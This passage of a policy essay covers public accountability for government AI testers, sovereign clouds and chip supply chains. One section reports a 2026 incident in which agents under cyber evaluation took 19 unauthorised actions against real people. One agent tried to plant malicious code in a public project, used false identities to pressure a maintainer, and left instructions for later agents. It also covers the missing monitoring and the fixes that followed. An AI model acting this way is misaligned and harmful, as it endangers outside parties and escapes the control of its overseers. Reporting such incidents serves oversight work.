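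The European AI Office has stronger legal powers than AISI or CAISI, because it can demand access to a model and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. But the AI Act does not require it to publish what an evaluation finds. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and information whose release would harm an investigation or public security. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice send the office a report on each model's systemic risks, but they have to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

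European citizens may therefore see no more of a test than British citizens do, even though European officials can demand to see more. Citizens may learn most when a company challenges a fine, because the Court of Justice of the EU can review it and some of the evidence would probably come out in court.

### A government that promotes, funds, buys and tests

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), which announced AISI's trends report, describes AI as "central to the government's mission of national renewal". The government also supports AI start-ups, sometimes in return for an option to invest, and plans to buy commercial cloud capacity. If AISI found a serious flaw in a product that the state had bought or backed, publishing the finding could cost the government money and embarrass ministers.

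This can distort public information without anyone lying. An official might delay a report until after a contract is signed, or choose a less awkward subject for the next one. Outsiders wouldn't notice, because they don't know the full list of tests.

Individuals can have conflicts of interest too. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. In 2026 Clifford took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on at ARIA. The committee chair Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Onwurah asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by excluding Clifford from particular decisions.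 Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act when it created the agency, so questions from MPs are one of the few ways to find out how such conflicts are handled.

AISI has another reason to be cautious, because a developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time. Governments can also interfere with access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that in September the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

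Some proposals would add to AISI's conflicts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British testing companies grow, for instance by setting standards that government buyers would require them to meet. They accept that this would need a political decision to widen AISI's role. The change might well produce more testers, but AISI would then be promoting an industry whose work it ought to check.

In the US, CAISI already works with a private company, Scale. CAISI appears to have been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes Scale's DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry. Scale also works for AI developers, and Meta bought almost half of the company in 2025. An agency that used DualChem to test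 one of Meta's models would be relying on a company in which Meta has a large stake.

One remedy is to give the testers the independence that auditors have. The GAO and Britain's National Audit Office report to legislators, and ministers cannot stop them from publishing. But an arm's-length body might get less access, because part of AISI's value to developers comes from its closeness to ministers and the security services. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to keep the final decision on which risks society should accept. The government could keep that decision while an independent official decides which test results to publish.

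### National AI clouds and the power of the state

The public also has an interest in how the state itself uses AI. Chhimpa (2025) argues in *How National AI Clouds Undermine Democracy* that a national cloud can put too much data and power in the same hands.

1. A government moves health, tax, education and welfare records onto one national platform.
2. Companies help to run it under contracts that often hide from legislators who can see the data and who controls the system.
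3. A small group of officials and executives can then combine and analyse the records, using methods that few outsiders understand well enough to challenge.
4. People who expect the state to watch them become less willing to speak or organise freely.

Chhimpa cites France's Bleu, which Capgemini and Orange run for regulated sectors, and Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which Microsoft built with the local company Core42. Chhimpa fears that such projects will replace dependence on foreign companies with a domestic dependence that citizens find even harder to contest.

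Chhimpa, a student researcher, describes dangers more than documented abuses. For example, the essay mentions nations that link biometric databases to sovereign clouds for predictive policing, but does not name them. The argument also applies much better to a cloud that runs public services than to a research machine such as Isambard-AI, whose work does not require the nation's tax records. And a government can build an intrusive database on Amazon's servers or on its own. Moving to a national cloud makes the greatest difference if a foreign supplier would have refused an abusive request, which is not guaranteed.

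Chhimpa would let governments keep national clouds. The main proposal is an independent board of technical experts, lawyers, ethicists and civil society representatives, with legal power to audit algorithms and reject uses that violate fundamental rights. The board would normally publish its findings. Chhimpa also wants legislators to pass a charter that limits how the state may use the data and gives people a way to seek redress. Some of this exists in Canada, where a binding directive requires federal departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems, report publicly and offer recourse.

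Another of Chhimpa's suggestions looks weaker. It is based on the right to data portability in EU data protection law, which lets people move their data from one provider to another. That right does not apply to data a public authority needs for its official tasks, and in any case there is no competing tax office to which people could move their tax records.

Freedom of information laws help only as far as officials comply or courts force them to. In the American case, officials released 132 pages and then refused to release more. An independent board has an advantage over an ordinary citizen because its members can read secret documents and report on them without publishing everything. In Britain, a senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, already inspects the intelligence agencies' secret surveillance work and produces an annual report. A similar office could inspect a national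 cloud or AISI's unpublished tests.

### The 2026 incident at AISI

In July 2026 AISI itself had to explain a failure. Its staff were comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks where a model can practise attacks). They ran seven models a total of 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

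| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25–28 July | Agents act against people and organisations outside the test |
| 28 July | AISI's security team notices unusual data transfers; staff stop the tests within about an hour |
| 4 August | AISI publishes a summary and a technical report |
| 7 September | The AI minister makes a statement to Parliament |
| 1 October | AISI says it has made the changes it promised and can resume most evaluations |
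| 13 October | MPs question AISI |
| 23 October | AISI publishes a study of why the main model behaved as it did |

AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week after the discovery, lists 19 unauthorised actions and names the models that took them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Unauthorised actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). These percentages are not reliable rates for the two models. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort and left public instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent of each other.

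AISI acknowledged that mistakes in the instructions led some agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also lacked monitoring designed to watch a test as it ran, which helps explain why nobody noticed the activity for up to three days.

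The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether this and similar incidents were stunts to show how powerful the developers' models were. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, because GitHub, the software platform the agents used, confirmed that they had broken its rules, and the episode embarrassed AISI as well as the developers.

#### What AISI changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them. Staff would have to justify giving a model internet access, and finer controls would limit what it could reach. New real-time monitoring would flag or block actions outside the test. AISI would also design tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task, and would check that the intended solution works.

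AISI had made all three changes by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, which AISI describes as a first phase. Both are government bodies, so the public must rely mainly on the government's account of these changes. AISI could not publish every detail of its defences without helping someone get round them, but an outside inspector could check them in private.

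In August, AISI said that it planned an outside review with METR, a non-profit evaluator, and that the two were still deciding what the review would cover. METR has the technical skill for this. But AISI chose the reviewer and had a say in the scope, and METR has received access and tokens from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were involved. An inspector appointed by Parliament would not have those ties.

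Anthropic has also analysed the incident itself, as AISI (2026) notes in its October study. Two accounts are useful because the organisations have different interests. AISI has some reason to emphasise the model's behaviour, and Anthropic some reason to emphasise the conditions of the test.

#### Who held AISI to account

AISI's own security team discovered the incident, and AISI chose to publish it. No AI-specific law appears to have required this, since the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's framework. An institute with worse security or less candid managers might have said nothing. The software maintainer might still have complained about malicious code, but without knowing that it came from a government test.

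Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about the incident nearly five weeks after AISI's report, though the summer recess may account for much of the delay. The statement also covered incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and set out the government's ambition to seize AI's economic opportunities, so the same minister was answering for AISI and promoting the technology it tests.

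MPs could ask harder questions. At the October hearing, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence, followed by representatives of four AI companies and finally by AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A committee can call witnesses and publish its conclusions, but it cannot order AISI to change a test.

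The committee's report of 18 November calls AISI's work "invaluable" and recommends strengthening it, including through legal powers of access to models. None of the ten gaps the report lists is about who supervises AISI. A law on incident reporting could provide some of that supervision if it covered public testers as well as companies. The need for supervision will grow if AISI gets the power to demand models, because it would then hold more dangerous systems and have less reason to keep developers' goodwill.

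### Opening public compute to outsiders

Public compute could also support scrutiny that does not depend on a government evaluator. A university or charity with enough accelerator time can test an open-weight model itself and publish the results without a minister's approval. Parts of such a system already exist.

| Design | What exists | What is only proposed or possible |
|---|---|---|
| Published allocations | EuroHPC and the American NAIRR pilot list projects they support; Britain announces some awards | A full register that also gives total hours for government testing |
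| Independent review | Other researchers score applications for computing time | A board with public members and power to reject harmful uses |
| Reserved hours | Britain guarantees separate tracks for AISI and start-ups | A fixed share for universities and civil society groups that examine AI |
| Reporting on results | Britain has commissioned an evaluation of its programme | Regular reports that decide whether funding continues |
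| Commons governance | Collaborations that make their own rules for a shared project | Users and affected citizens setting the rules for the machine itself |

A register would be easy to compile, since the operators of these machines already record who uses them. Some of AISI's work has to stay secret, but a single annual figure for its hours would reveal nothing about particular tests. It would show whether the government was keeping its guarantee to AISI despite demand from start-ups.

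Outside evaluators would also need few reserved hours, since one per cent of Isambard-AI's annual capacity would cover several long tests of a model the size of Kimi K3. Keeping the tests safe would be harder. AISI has a security team, and its AI agents still reached real people. A charity testing a model's ability to attack computers would need the public machine's operator to provide similar network controls and monitoring. The operator would then see more of the charity's work, so the rules would have to bar the operator from passing on what it saw.

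Commons governance would change who makes the rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) takes the idea from Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for studying how communities manage shared resources. Ostrom found irrigation systems, fisheries and pastures that their users had run successfully for centuries without privatising them or handing them to the state. The lasting ones tended to share eight features, including clear membership, rules that users could help to change, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that grew with the offence, and cheap ways to settle disputes.

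For a supercomputer, this might mean that researchers can elect the people who set allocation rules, see how everyone uses their computing hours, and appeal refusals. A group that misused its time might get a warning first and lose access only if it did so again.

Garrido-Merchán counts EuroHPC and NAIRR as examples of pooled public compute. But he thinks a commons differs most clearly from a company or a regulator in that its users can change the rules, and in both schemes governments and their agencies make the main rules. BigScience, an international collaboration that built an openly licensed language model on a publicly granted supercomputer, came closer to a commons. Its members could organise their own project, though the state still decided whether they could use the supercomputer.

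Ostrom's theory of shared resources fits computing power only in part. When one team uses an accelerator-hour, no one else can use it, as with water from a shared canal. But Ostrom studied resources from which it is hard to exclude people, and the owner of a supercomputer can exclude anyone by closing their account. Users can therefore govern a state-owned machine only as long as the state lets them, unless a law protects their role.

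The users' interests may also differ from the public's. Most people affected by AI will never apply for time on a supercomputer. If scientists and start-ups made the rules, they might share the computing time among themselves and leave little for anyone who wanted to test a start-up's product. A governing body would need members who represent the public as well as users.

Stinckwich and colleagues recommend a strategy for public-interest access to compute that covers developing, adapting and running models. They would tie continued funding to periodic reports on outcomes, and require a clear statement of who is responsible for each part of a system and how people can seek redress. These recommendations are for AI systems that qualify as digital public goods, meaning open technology that meets an international standard for serving development goals, though no AI system has yet received that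 status.

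## What makes a cloud sovereign, and what foreign law can still reach

A government can set strict rules for its own supercomputer, but many public bodies, including AISI, do much of their work on rented commercial clouds. A foreign company may own those machines, and a foreign court may be able to give that company orders. Cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to address this concern, but the protection varies widely.

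### Five kinds of control

A cloud customer can try to control five things:

1. Where the data sits. Storing data in France puts the machines within reach of French courts, but staff in another country may still be able to log in.
2. Who operates the service. Administrators can often copy data, change settings or shut a system down, so it matters who employs them and where they work.
3. Who holds the encryption keys. A thief or a foreign agency that copies encrypted data cannot read it without the key.
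4. Who owns the provider. Owners appoint managers and give them instructions, and the owners' government can give instructions to the owners.
5. Who maintains the software. The company that writes the updates could add a hidden way in, or stop supplying security fixes.

Companies often offer some of these without the others. Amazon opened its AWS European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. In May, a French parliamentary inquiry questioned Amazon, Microsoft and Google under oath (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Amazon's witness testified that the new cloud is physically separate from Amazon's others, that European staff run it day to day, and that it could keep working if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. That gives customers more control over location and operation, but Amazon still owns the service and writes its software. Bleu, a French cloud run by Orange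 and Capgemini, goes further, because Microsoft supplies the software but neither owns nor operates the service.

### How an American order reaches a European server

The foreign law that worries European governments most is the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018. Richard (2025), in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, explains that it covers any data in a provider's possession, custody or control, inside the United States or not. A typical demand would go roughly like this:

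1. American investigators learn that a cloud provider under US jurisdiction holds files that may be relevant to a crime.
2. They ask an American judge for a warrant. They have to show good reason to think the files contain evidence of a crime that US courts can try.
3. They serve the warrant on the provider, without going through the customer or the country where the server stands. If a European subsidiary stores the files and its American parent controls them, the parent has to produce them.
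4. The provider can contest the warrant, for example because obeying it would break another country's law. The court may then weigh the interests of the two countries, a principle known as comity.
5. If the provider loses, it has to hand over what it can retrieve. The authorities may also be able to stop it from telling the customer.

Moving data to Europe therefore does not protect it if the company that controls it is subject to American courts. European ownership helps but may not be enough. Richard notes that the Act can also apply to non-American companies with American customers.

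Under EU data protection law, a foreign court order for personal data has force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A provider could therefore have to break either American or European law. The EU also claims such reach. As Microsoft's witness pointed out at the May hearing, a 2023 EU regulation lets authorities in one member state order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever it is stored.

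For a government's own secrets, section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) may matter more. It lets American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' data from American providers without a warrant for each person. The EU's highest court struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020. In the second case, it found that US intelligence collection was disproportionate and that Europeans had too few ways to challenge it. In September 2025, the EU courts rejected a first challenge to the current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, brought by Philippe Latombe, the French MP who chaired the May 2026 hearing.

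Sanctions are a separate danger from the CLOUD Act, which gives access to data, because a sanctions order can force an American company to stop serving a customer. Encryption keeps the customer's data confidential but doesn't keep the service running. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, reminded the companies that Washington had used legal tools designed to fight terrorism to sanction judges of the International Criminal Court.

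### Microsoft's testimony

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned two Microsoft France managers about data that French public bodies entrust to Microsoft through UGAP, the state's central purchasing body. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector.

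PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that Lagarde described a contractual guarantee, in force since January 2025, that European customers' data does not leave the EU. Carniaux said that Microsoft resists unfounded requests, but added, "If we are compelled, we provide the data," as translated in ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*.

The rapporteur then asked Carniaux to guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass this data to the US government without the French authorities' consent. BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle* gives the answer in English: "No, I can't guarantee that, but again, this has never happened."

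Carniaux confirmed that Microsoft must obey a valid order, which is a strong reason not to rely on a data centre's address. But this does not settle what happens when Microsoft holds only encrypted data, or when a French company runs Microsoft's software on its own machines. BornCity therefore goes too far in concluding that a sovereign cloud involving American companies is "legally dead".

At the 2026 hearing, Chatelain asked all three companies whether they would have to hand over French data once they had lost every appeal. Google's witness replied that the company cooperates with judges in every country where it operates. Microsoft's and Amazon's witnesses did not answer yes or no, and Chatelain took that as a yes.

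The companies insisted such cases are very rare. Microsoft said it had never disclosed a European public administration's data and had disclosed one private company's data in three years. Amazon's transparency reports recorded no disclosure to the US government of data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Latombe doubted that anyone could publish exact totals when some orders are secret, and Google reports its FISA figures only in bands such as 0 to 500. Still, there is little evidence of routine access under the CLOUD Act. The worry is an exceptional disclosure, perhaps during a dispute between governments, that the customer might never find out about.

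### Three technical defences

If a provider cannot read the data, it can hand over only encrypted files in response to a court order. The companies therefore rely heavily on technical protection, and at the hearing they gave their own account of how well it works.

#### Customer-held keys

Cloud companies normally encrypt stored data, but often keep the keys in the same cloud. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, cites this as one reason encryption alone does not adequately protect data from foreign law. A customer can instead keep the keys on its own equipment or with another company, such as the French defence group Thales. The cloud company then has to request a key each time it opens a file, and the customer can refuse.

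Encryption with a key the customer holds works well for backups and archives, which nobody needs to process, but much less well for AI. A language model turns a question into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, and in ordinary practice both must be unencrypted. Researchers can calculate on encrypted data, but the methods are far too slow for large models. The customer therefore has to release the key, which leaves the prompt, the documents the model reads and its answer unencrypted in the provider's memory. An agent working for hours may keep millions of tokens there. Withdrawing the key later stops further work but does not recover copies already made.

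#### Confidential computing

Confidential computing, the technique behind the secure enclaves proposed for testing closed models, is meant to close this gap by also keeping data encrypted in the machine's memory. The customer's key system releases the key only after receiving proof that the chip is running the expected program. Microsoft's witness testified that the company could not supply data protected in this way if the customer kept the keys in its own vault.

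The customer now has to trust the chip's designer, usually an American company, and whoever writes the low-level software the chip loads at startup. The provider also physically holds the machine, and researchers have repeatedly broken memory protection by attaching equipment to the hardware. A large model is harder to protect because it runs across many accelerators, and the protection has to cover each of them and the links between them.

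Protection is weakest in a hosted AI service, where the cloud company supplies the program that receives the prompt. The chip can prove that this program is running, but not that the program keeps no copy of the prompt, so the customer has to inspect the code or trust the company.

Amazon's Nitro system takes a related approach, using hardware and software to keep Amazon staff from accessing customers' data. Amazon's witness argued that the company cannot be required to hand over data it cannot access. That argument is persuasive as long as the design stays the same, but Amazon maintains the design, and it is less clear what would happen if a government ordered the company to change it.

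#### Disconnected operation

A customer can also run the provider's software on machines that are not connected to the provider, so the provider cannot read the data or switch the system off remotely. Google and Microsoft sell such systems, including AI models, and Google's witness named defence and finance as keen buyers.

Somebody has to carry security updates into a disconnected system, and each one could bring in a fault or a hidden function. If sanctions stopped the updates, the system would keep running but become steadily less secure. An isolated AI model also stays as it was on the day of installation, so it falls behind as developers release better ones every few months. If an American company's staff operate the isolated site, a court could still order their employer to retrieve data from it.

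### SecNumCloud and Europe's missing certificate

France has gone furthest in turning these concerns into rules. SecNumCloud, a security qualification from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, has 360 requirements that combine technical protection with limits on foreign ownership. The provider must have its head office in the EU. A single non-EU shareholder can hold at most 24% of the capital and votes, and all non-EU shareholders together can hold at most 39%. Most administration and maintenance must take place in Europe.

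More than ten services had the qualification by late 2025. Since 2024, French law has required central government bodies to give especially sensitive data this kind of protection, though the decree with the detailed rules was still with the Council of State in December 2025.

ANSSI treats ownership and operation as essential, so American-owned clouds cannot qualify, but it accepts foreign software under European supervision. In December 2025 it qualified a service from S3NS, a Thales-controlled company that runs Google's cloud technology. Google has an observer's seat on S3NS's board, with no vote or veto.

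France tried to extend its approach to the whole EU through the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). In 2023, with support from German and Italian ministers, it got a "high+" level based on SecNumCloud into a working draft. According to Richard, Germany moved away from that position after Amazon announced a €7.8 billion sovereign cloud there, and American trade associations complained to Washington. The level disappeared from the working documents in April 2024, and the EU has still not adopted the scheme.

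The European Commission now wants to handle technical security and foreign control separately. In its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026), it argues that cybersecurity certificates suit technical risks but not concerns about foreign control. Work is to resume on the EUCS as a purely technical certification scheme, and CADA would deal with foreign control.

### CADA's four assurance levels

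CADA would require almost every cloud service that public bodies buy to meet one of four "Union assurance levels". Bodies doing general administration or tourism marketing could use level 1. Those that help preserve public order, for example in energy, healthcare, policing or defence, would need level 2 or above. Each member state would assess the risks and decide which level each activity needs. The rules would also cover AI systems that run on a provider's servers, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

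The detailed criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

**Level 1** is a self-assessment. The provider must be established in the EU and keep its infrastructure and customers' data there, unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise. It can use support staff outside the EU if it keeps track of what they do. A foreign-controlled provider must also show that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a rule, so this condition would probably exclude Chinese-owned clouds.

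**Level 2** requires an independent audit. All staff and technical support must be in the EU. The service also needs a cybersecurity certificate rated at least "substantial", which comes from a national scheme until the EUCS is ready. Foreign companies may not train their AI on data generated by use of the service. The provider must list all its software components, let auditors examine the source code of important foreign ones, and plan how to replace them. A foreign-owned provider can qualify if it proves that its owner and its owner's government cannot read customers' data, disrupt the service or make it enforce foreign sanctions.

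**Level 3** excludes providers under foreign control, apart from those in countries the Commission has recognised. Staff must be EU citizens, and those who handle classified information need security clearance. Foreign software is still allowed, with the same audits and replacement plans as at level 2.

**Level 4** has no exception for allies and requires a certificate rated "high". No foreign country or company may have effective control over how the software is designed, maintained or developed. Even at this level, the hardware's origin does not count, so the cloud could be full of American accelerators, provided they were in the EU.

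#### The route for allied countries

The Commission could recognise a country for level 3 if the EU had found the country's data protection adequate, its law did not allow the government to make cloud companies degrade or cut off their services, and it kept its own market open to European providers. Companies from that country would then have to prove the same separation from their owners as at level 2.

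Britain and Japan already have the necessary data protection decisions. The United States has only the Data Privacy Framework, which covers companies that sign up to it, and WSGR Data Advisor says it is unclear whether that would be enough. American sanctions powers look like a bigger obstacle, because the US government could use them to make a company stop serving a European customer.

#### Points for European value

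CADA would also require public bodies to consider "Union added value" when they compare bids, such as research done in the EU or components designed or made there. Inside Global Tech, another law firm's blog, reports that the bill's recitals suggest a maximum of 15 points out of 120 for this, or 12.5%.

If a European bidder gets all 15 points and an American one gets 5, the American bidder can still win by scoring more than 10 points higher on price, quality and the other criteria combined. The criterion could easily decide a close contest, although the bill describes it as "ancillary and not decisive".

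#### Where the bill stands

CADA is not yet law. The Commission published the proposal on 3 June 2026. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* page. Both can propose amendments, and they must agree on a single text. The EESC's *Cloud and AI Development Act* page showed in August that the committee, which advises them, was still drafting its opinion.

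In *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's own quality reviewer, approved the supporting analysis only at the third attempt, on 8 May. The Board still wanted a clearer account of what it would cost customers to move to another cloud.

### Three services, level by level

The table applies the draft criteria to three common arrangements. The answers are estimates, since no auditor has yet used the criteria.

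| Service | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hyperscaler's European region | Probably | Doubtful without major changes | Only if the Commission recognises the US | No |
| A locally owned operator using American software | Yes | Probably | Probably | Not while the American company controls the software |
| A European-owned provider | Yes | Yes, with a certificate and audit | Yes, with EU staff | Depends on its software |

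An ordinary European region of Amazon, Microsoft or Google might need only small changes to meet level 1. Microsoft, for example, promises to keep data within a European boundary, but that boundary includes the countries of the European Free Trade Association, and so Switzerland, which is outside the EU. Microsoft might have to narrow the boundary or get each customer's agreement.

Level 2 is much harder to meet. A separate service like Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud could probably meet the rules on staff and location. But the Commission's list of audit evidence includes proof that a foreign-controlled provider is unable to comply "legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request. Good encryption might make compliance technically impossible, but an American-owned company probably could not make itself legally unable to obey an American court. The list is only guidance, so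 a lenient auditor might accept the technical proof alone. Hyperscalers' access to a large part of the public market could depend on how auditors interpret that phrase.

S3NS, for example, is a locally owned operator in which Google has no vote, and a note in the annexes accepts joint ventures with foreign companies, apparently at level 3. Auditors would still look beyond the shareholders, and could treat a very important long-term supply contract as a form of control if other structural ties accompany it. S3NS relies on Google for its main product. S3NS would also need a tested plan for moving to other software, or at least for keeping basic functions running. It would fail level 4 while Google decides how the software develops.

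Google's witness told the May hearing that the Commission had already chosen S3NS, as part of a consortium, for its own sensitive needs. That choice, made before CADA was published, suggests that the Commission does not consider European-controlled software essential for all sensitive work.

A European-owned provider has the simplest route to level 3, though it must keep any American subsidiary away from European customers' data. Whether it reaches level 4 depends on how auditors treat open-source software. Most clouds run on Linux, whose many contributors include large American companies, and the annexes define effective control broadly enough to include influence over maintenance priorities. If auditors applied that definition strictly, hardly any provider would pass. They might instead treat a provider's right to copy the code and maintain its own version as sufficient, since nobody can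 take that right away.

### Protectionism, security and missing features

American companies see the framework as a trade barrier. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon, calls it discriminatory and predicts fragmentation "in 27 different ways" as each member state makes its own assessments. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement requires the EU to treat American bidders no worse than European ones in the contracts it covers, unless an exception such as security applies.

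Defenders can reply that the restrictions rise with the risk. The French Senate's law committee narrowed a national bill for this reason, after ANSSI told it that foreign powers are not equally interested in all public data. CADA likewise leaves level 1 open to American-owned companies. The 15 points are harder to defend on security grounds. Assembling a server in Europe may create jobs there, but it does not by itself make data safer, so this part of the bill is mainly industrial policy.

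Requirements could differ between countries, a fair concern that Inside Global Tech also raises. A hospital in one country might need level 2 while a similar hospital across the border needs level 3. The Commission would provide a common assessment template and could limit these differences by setting levels for particular activities. Providers already face differences today, because France has SecNumCloud and many other countries have nothing comparable.

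The companies also argue that large global clouds are safer. Amazon's witness testified that AWS had blocked more than 300 million attempted ransomware attacks in 2025 and could use what it learned to protect every customer. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, AWS helped move more than ten petabytes of data from 42 Ukrainian public authorities out of reach of missiles. A strict rule against moving data abroad could have prevented this transfer.

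CADA partly addresses this problem. At levels 1 to 3, a public body can explicitly require storage outside the EU, and a provider can spread copies across 27 countries. Level 4 has no such exception for sensitive data, so a country at war could not legally send its most important records to Britain or Canada. Legislators could add an emergency clause without weakening the rest. A small European provider may well have weaker defences against ordinary cyberattacks than Amazon, which is why the higher levels also require a cybersecurity certificate.

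Customers of sovereign clouds also get fewer features. S3NS took five years to get about 30 services qualified, while AWS offers more than 200 on its normal cloud and over 100 on its European one. The S3NS qualification does not cover ready-made applications such as office software, and the French government has planned exemptions for office software in some ministries. SecNumCloud services cost 25–40% more than the same provider's unqualified ones, according to a Court of Auditors estimate that Richard cites. The gap in features may narrow, since S3NS is still adding services. Until then, a public body that chooses a higher level than it needs will pay more for fewer features.

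### What a level 4 cloud would add to testing a model

A level 4 cloud would be most useful to an evaluator testing an open-weight model with secret questions, as in a national security test. The evaluator could download the weights and run them where no foreign owner could watch the test, stop it or be ordered to copy the results. The ban on using customers' data to train foreign AI would also help protect the questions. That ban begins at level 2, so an evaluator whose questions were confidential but not secret might not need level 4.

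A sovereign cloud would do little to protect a test of a closed model, because the tester would have to send every question out of that cloud to the developer's servers. The sovereignty criteria do not cover how a model behaves, who may test it or whether the public sees the results. The AI Act would still govern access for testing, and the Commission notes that the Act does not deal with sovereignty.

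CADA might make some tests harder. The framework would apply to EU institutions, including the AI Office, and remotely hosted AI systems count as cloud services. If the AI Office decided that its most sensitive work needed level 4, it might not be allowed to send secret test questions to an American developer's API. The developer could install a copy of the model in the European cloud, but few developers are likely to agree to share their weights. An exemption for testing would avoid this problem by letting the AI Office decide case by case which questions the developer could safely see.

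## Dependence on foreign chips and foreign models

The strictest level of the EU's proposed cloud law would still let a European provider fill its data centre with American accelerators. A state that owns its supercomputer still depends on the companies that make the parts and on the governments those companies obey. Most states also depend on foreign companies for the best models, and in June 2026 users around the world lost access to two of those models in a single evening.

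### What a public supercomputer is made of

Companies on three continents helped make Isambard-AI, Britain's public supercomputer in Bristol. Nvidia designed the computer's superchips in California, using processor cores from Arm, a British company that Japan's SoftBank controls. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The American firm HPE assembled the computer and supplied its network.

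| Part | Main suppliers | Who could withhold it | Effect on a machine already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD and other American companies | The company or the US government | No replacements or upgrades |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 | Taiwan, or the US through its rules on American technology | The same |
| Lithography | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines | The Dutch government, often under American pressure | None for years |
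| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea or the US | No replacements |
| Networking | Nvidia, HPE, Broadcom | The company or the US government | Failed switches stay broken |
| Drivers and firmware | The chip's designer | The company or the US government | Keeps running, without fixes |

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. ASML's monopoly gives Europe some bargaining power, but that power takes effect slowly because a chip factory that cannot buy a new machine can keep using its old ones. Customers would notice the missing chips only much later.

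Memory is the part in shortest supply in 2026. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already claimed its whole output for 2026, and by December Micron had also sold its high-bandwidth memory for 2026. A new memory factory takes two years or more to build, so manufacturers cannot end the shortage quickly. Hyperscalers can sign for supply a year ahead, but a public body may have to wait for a budget vote first, as some EU member states did with the gigafactories.

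Britain could keep using Isambard-AI if chip deliveries stopped, because accelerators do not normally need their maker's permission to run. They do need drivers (the software through which programs use the chip) and firmware (the software built into the chip and its circuit boards), and Nvidia writes both for the chips in Isambard-AI. Without updates, the operator could not fix newly discovered security flaws, and software for the latest models would gradually stop supporting the old drivers. The machine would also lose capacity as accelerators failed. An embargo would therefore degrade it over years, which leaves some time to find another supplier.

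### Export controls on chips

The US Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips according to their performance. Anyone selling a controlled chip to a restricted country needs a licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories, including TSMC's, make with American technology. China is the main target, and Washington has tightened and loosened the limits on Chinese buyers several times.

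Public buyers in allied countries have mostly been able to buy what they could afford. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to limiting them by law. It exempted 18 allies, including Britain, France and Germany, but capped most other countries at roughly 50,000 advanced accelerators each, or 100,000 if their government signed a security agreement with Washington. The capped countries included Switzerland, Poland, Portugal and Greece. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, with 10,752 superchips, would have fitted under the cap, but an EU gigafactory with 72,000 processors in Poland or Portugal would have exceeded it unless the host government had signed an agreement.

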